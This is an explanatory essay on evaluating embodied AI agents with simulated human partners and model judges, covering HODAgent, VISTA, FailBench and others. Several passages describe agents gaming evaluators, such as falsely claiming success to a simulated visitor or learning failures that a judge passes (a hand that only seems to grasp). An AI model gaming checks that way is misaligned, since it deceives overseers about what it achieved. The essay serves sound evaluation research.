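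Releasing everything would have been difficult, but the team could have published the videos and verdicts without the simulator. Outsiders could then have re-rated the continuations and calculated error bars for each scenario, though they couldn't have tested their own agents.

The drawback of publishing test material is that developers can then tune their agents to it. BASALT's eleven test seeds for each task are public, so a team could train its agent on those worlds until it had memorised the location of every cave. DeepMind's plan to issue its suite in numbered versions suggests a compromise, in which a laboratory could keep the current version private and publish each old one, with its recordings and verdicts, when a new version replaces it.

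## Can a model replace the human partner or the human judge?

Even if a laboratory publishes its recordings, people still have to rate every new agent, and in a live evaluation they also have to take part. A model can now play the person who gives the instructions, or judge from a recording whether the agent succeeded. If a model plays the partner, nobody in the episode actually wants anything, so the requests and reactions are only as realistic as the model. A model judge's output determines whether a fuzzy goal counts as met, even if people would disagree.

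### A partner that reacts on cue

A simulated partner is a model that plays the human's part and reacts to the agent during the episode. If the agent picks up the orange cup when asked for the red one, the simulated partner can object, unlike a replayed recording of a person. The simulated partner can also object in the same words and at the same point whenever an agent makes that mistake, so it is more consistent than live setters.

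*HODAgent*, from August 2026, describes an agent for humanoid robots and a simulated test for it. The robot guides visitors around indoor spaces such as a car showroom, and a language model plays the visitor. Each test runs as follows:

1. A case fixes the scene, the places the visitor wants to see and their order, the visitor's persona, and a policy for what the visitor may do and when.
2. The model writes the visitor's messages one at a time. It receives the conversation, the robot's reported actions and the visible scene, but not the robot's internal plans.
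3. The policy limits the kind of message, such as a new request or a clarification. The persona affects only the phrasing. A "time-limited" visitor wants short answers, for example, while an "evidence-cautious" one wants the robot to admit what is uncertain.
4. Software checks each message before sending it. If the message mentions a place outside the case, the software sends a prepared message instead.
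5. In some cases, the visitor tells the robot to stop while it is walking, and later tells it to continue to the same place.
6. Afterwards, a program checks the log to see whether the robot reached the right places in the right order and gave the required final answer.
7. Separately, a language model called the Service Judge decides whether the robot's replies were relevant, clear, accurate and suited to the persona, and whether the robot respected any interruption.

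An episode succeeds only if it passes both checks. A robot fails if it talks well but doesn't go anywhere, or if it visits every place but then describes the route wrongly.

The simulator, not the visitor model, determines when the robot has reached a goal, and the model's instructions include a warning not to rely on the robot's claims of success. Otherwise, a robot could persuade the model to move on by falsely claiming success.

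### What the two checks caught

The developers ran 164 cases in 22 scenes. They compared their agent with ReAct, a standard method in which a language model picks each action based on the current request, its observations and the result of its last action. They ran both agents on each of two language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B ("35B" and "27B" in the table).

| Episodes that passed | ReAct, 35B | HODAgent, 35B | ReAct, 27B | HODAgent, 27B |
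|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task check | 87.2% | 92.1% | 75.0% | 96.3% |
| The Service Judge | 75.6% | 91.5% | 76.8% | 94.5% |
| Both | 75.0% | 84.8% | 72.6% | 91.5% |

With the 35B model, ReAct passed the task check in 87.2% of episodes but passed both the task and service checks in only 75.0%. In about one episode in eight, it completed the task but failed the service check.

In one of these failures, the visitor asked for a sofa and then for the entrance to the reception hall. On the way to the entrance, the visitor told the robot to stop and wait. HODAgent stopped, but ReAct walked on to the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped. ReAct still passed the task check because it had reached both places in the right order. Only the Service Judge failed it. The log records whether the robot cancelled its walk, so a program could have checked this more reliably than a language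 model.

Like scripted tests, the task check can also fail an agent because of its wording. In another case, ReAct reached the sofa but said it was "near" it, which did not count as stating its final location.

Only 15 of the 164 cases include an interruption. An agent that failed all 15 and passed everything else would score 91%, about the same as the best result in the table, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether an agent stops when interrupted. The interruptions are also changes of plan, which researchers could script without a model. A simulated partner's main advantage is that it can object to a particular mistake, and the test doesn't yet make much use of this.

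### Do simulated users behave like people?

A simulated partner can follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike a person. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) measured realism in three ways, but it tested software assistants for a shop and an exam provider, not robots.

First, a language model judged whether the simulated user's messages fitted its assigned goal, profile and knowledge. The simulators scored between 92% and 100%. Second, two people rated 300 conversations from 1 to 3 for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the goal. Third, four people read only the user's side of each conversation and guessed whether a human or a bot had written it, or said they were unsure. A quarter of those conversations came from real customers. Readers sometimes mistake real people for bots, so a simulator can be as convincing as a customer without fooling everyone.

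The first two measures didn't always agree. With the exam assistant, the model judge found one simulator consistent with its goal 99.7% of the time and another 97.8%. People rated the second higher, giving it an average of 2.36 out of 3 and the first 2.16. With 50 conversations each, the reversal could be chance, but people's rating of the first simulator was still far below the model judge's near-perfect score.

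Consistency with a profile is also a narrow idea of realism, since real customers forget things and change their minds. Small departures from realism can hide an assistant's failures. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer volunteered account details, and the shopping assistant processed the return. When another simulator gave only the order number the assistant had requested, the assistant failed to find the order and didn't ask for anything else to identify the account.

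Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people and 31 simulators talk to the same customer-service agent about the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models specially trained to imitate users. The researchers attribute the lower success rates to those four models' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions.

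The simulated users were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1% of messages from the model GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of people's. The simulated users also blamed the agent less and changed their own approach more often, in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages compared with 8.4% of people's. A partner that quietly rephrases its request does part of the agent's work and gives the agent fewer objections to respond to. These counts cover all messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so they are only indirect evidence about corrections.

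Telling the model to act more like a person may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested, on 50 tasks, a prompt based on their findings, and the overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Averages that hide errors, and rankings that flip

Simulated users can give nearly the right average score even when their scores at particular levels of difficulty are far off. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages differ by only about five points, but the typical gap at a given level of difficulty was 15 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, but only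 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

The first gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers assigned difficulty from five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks would therefore have succeeded in further simulated runs too. The small number of runs doesn't explain the second gap as easily.

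The choice of simulator also affects the results. On a larger set of tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user. A laboratory that tests two agents with different simulators could mistake a difference between the simulators for an improvement in the agent.

Neither study tests whether simulated users rank several agents as people do. Inflated scores don't change a ranking if every agent's score rises equally, but some may rise more than others. In a hypothetical comparison, half of people's requests leave out a detail, while the simulated user always gives every detail. Agent A asks for missing details and succeeds at 85% of both complete and incomplete requests. Agent B never asks, and succeeds at 90% of complete requests and 40% of incomplete ones. B therefore beats A with the simulated user, 90% to 85%, but loses to A with people,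 65% to 85%.

| | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (asks) | 85% | 85% |
| Agent B (guesses) | 65% | 90% |

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For embodied agents, researchers should also compare how live setters and simulated partners react. They could show both the same kinds of mistake and record how often each objects, how soon and in what words. A simulated partner with a body needs further checks, such as whether it steps aside or holds out a hand as a person would.

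### A person with a script

A trained person can give scripted corrections instead. The script specifies when to speak and what to say, for example: "When the gripper closes on the wrong cup, say 'No, the blue one.'" The person recognises the mistake, so researchers don't need software to detect it. This is especially useful with physical robots, where no simulator reports which cup the gripper is holding. Because the wording is set in advance, the person also can't give a weak agent more helpful corrections.

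Her timing will vary, though, and the instruction-switching tests in *DeRail* showed that a delay of a few steps can determine whether a robot changes course. Researchers should record when she spoke and check that she was equally quick with every agent. They should also compare her corrections with those of untrained setters, since a rehearsed sentence may be easier to follow than a startled "not that!"

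The trials of *HODAgent* on a physical robot come close to this design. People gave all the commands by voice, and some trials included a spoken correction while the robot was moving. The robot passed 6 of the 10 trials with a correction, and 9 of the 10 that tested whether it could halt and return to a stable stance. Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%.

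In one episode, the robot was walking towards a person who said "Stop approaching me!" The agent was still processing the sentence 1.46 seconds later, when the robot began to move forward another 0.3 metres. It then abandoned the task. A rater might reasonably count this as obeying, but the person in front of the robot might not.

### A judge can be poor on episodes and good on averages

A model judge takes a recording and the instruction and returns a verdict. In 2020, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained one on human labels of whether instructions were carried out successfully in the team's simulated house. The model processed frames from the solver's point of view and estimated the probability of success. All its training episodes showed two people playing together.

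Its balanced accuracy was 82.17% on new episodes between people. On episodes by the team's best agent it was only 62.47%, when guessing would give 50%. Yet the success rates it predicted for different agents followed the human ratings closely, with an R² of 0.923. (R² measures how well points fit a line, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

These results are compatible because errors on individual episodes can largely cancel out in an average. Let *s* be the share of successes that the judge passes, *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, and *p* the agent's true success rate. On average, the judge's score for the agent is

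*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

which is a straight line in *p*. A judge that passes 65% of successes and 40% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, and it gives these scores:

| True success rate | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% |

The scores are badly wrong as estimates, and the gaps between them are only a quarter of their true size. But they rank the agents correctly, and the fit is perfect. With 10,000 episodes per agent, chance would move each score by only about half a point, so a five-point gap would be clear.

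The argument fails if the judge's error rates differ between agents. Another agent might succeed 40% of the time but have failures that look more like successes, so that the judge passes 55% of them. It would score 59%, ahead of the agent that actually succeeds 60% of the time. DeepMind's judge evidently didn't have constant error rates, since it was much less accurate on the agent's episodes than on people's. Its averages probably remained useful because the agents were so different, with human-rated success rates from about 2% to 57%. Ranking agents whose success rates are within a few points of each other would be harder.

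### What current judges get wrong

Researchers now mostly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can judge tasks they weren't specifically trained for. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. The newer general-purpose models that RoboColosseum tested as robot controllers may be better judges, but *FailBench* didn't include them.

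The models' accuracy depended mainly on what they had to see. They were nearly always right when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but close to guessing when it depended on whether two things were touching. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks with a lot of contact, where a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in.

When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success". Letting them reason more didn't help, and their wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome helped, but raised the best model's balanced accuracy by only about two points.

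Special training often helps less than its developers' results suggest. In *FailBench*, the models trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a judge trained on more than 52,000 episode records, but this figure is for new episodes on the same model of robot. The judge's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random success a higher score than a random failure, was 0.993 on the familiar robot and 0.890 on episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The original model, without the special training, had an AUROC of 0.900 on the unfamiliar episodes.

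Model judges don't all err in the same direction, so no single correction works for all of them. *OSCAR* (2026) compares a vision-language judge with human labels on 100 clips from RoboArena, half of them successes. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 78 clips. It passed only 10% of failures but missed about a third of successes, so it would give an agent that succeeds half the time a score of 38%.

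### What to check a judge against

The most useful check is a set of human labels for episodes by the agent under test, with accuracy on successes and failures reported separately. Researchers can then estimate the true success rate by turning the earlier formula around:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the error rates from *OSCAR*, a judge's score of 44% becomes (0.44 − 0.10) / (0.66 − 0.10) = 61%. This correction requires people to label only 100 clips, and the model judges the rest. But the 66% comes from only 50 successes, so its 95% margin is about 13 points either way. Allowing for that margin alone, the true rate could be from 49% to 79%.

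Some published checks are weaker. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with a simulator's verdict on 81.6% of 256 real simulator clips. To compare models that generate robot videos, the researchers drew their main test set from the clips GPT-5.4 had judged correctly. That is reasonable for the comparison, but results on this set don't measure how GPT-5.4 handles the clips it gets wrong.

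*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes choosing two of three model judges because they agreed with each other most. Their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, since two models that both pass unclear attempts will also agree. The researchers also checked their main trend against measures that don't use model judges.

Verdicts on service need different labels from verdicts on task success. Observers can tell whether a peg is in its hole, but the person who talked to the agent knows best whether the conversation was tiresome. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than a point higher than the people who had talked to it did, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. The Service Judge in *HODAgent* could have a similar bias, and the paper leaves the comparison with human judgments to future work.

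A rule-based check needs human labels too. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered 70.6% successful. Some participants may have been pleased to get something that company policy forbade, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the rule is wrong.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Navasardyan and colleagues point out that robotics researchers also use such verdicts as rewards. Training then favours whatever the judge passes, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. In an invented example, the judge passes 90% of successes, 5% of obvious failures and 70% of failures that look like successes. Training changes the kind of failure but not the number of successes:

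| Out of 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 50 |
| Obvious failures | 40 | 10 |
| Failures that look like successes | 10 | 40 |
| Judge's score | 54% | 73.5% |

The score rises by almost 20 points although the agent is no better at the task. Correcting the score with error rates measured before training would overstate success even more. The judge used to pass 18% of failures and now passes 57%, so correcting with the old rate would give a success rate of 77%. People need to label new episodes after training to measure the error rates again.

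A second model for the final evaluation helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. *FailBench* suggests that judging contact is hard for all the models it covers, so an agent that learns to hold its gripper just short of an object might get passing scores from several of them.

An agent can adapt to a simulated partner in the same way. For instance, it may never ask questions because its partner always volunteers the details. *HODAgent* uses one model, qwen3.7-plus, as both the visitor and the Service Judge, and describes plans to train models on the episodes that its evaluation produces. Later scores from the same visitor and judge would then be weak evidence of improvement. In 2022, DeepMind avoided this problem by having live setters judge an agent trained on a model's rewards.
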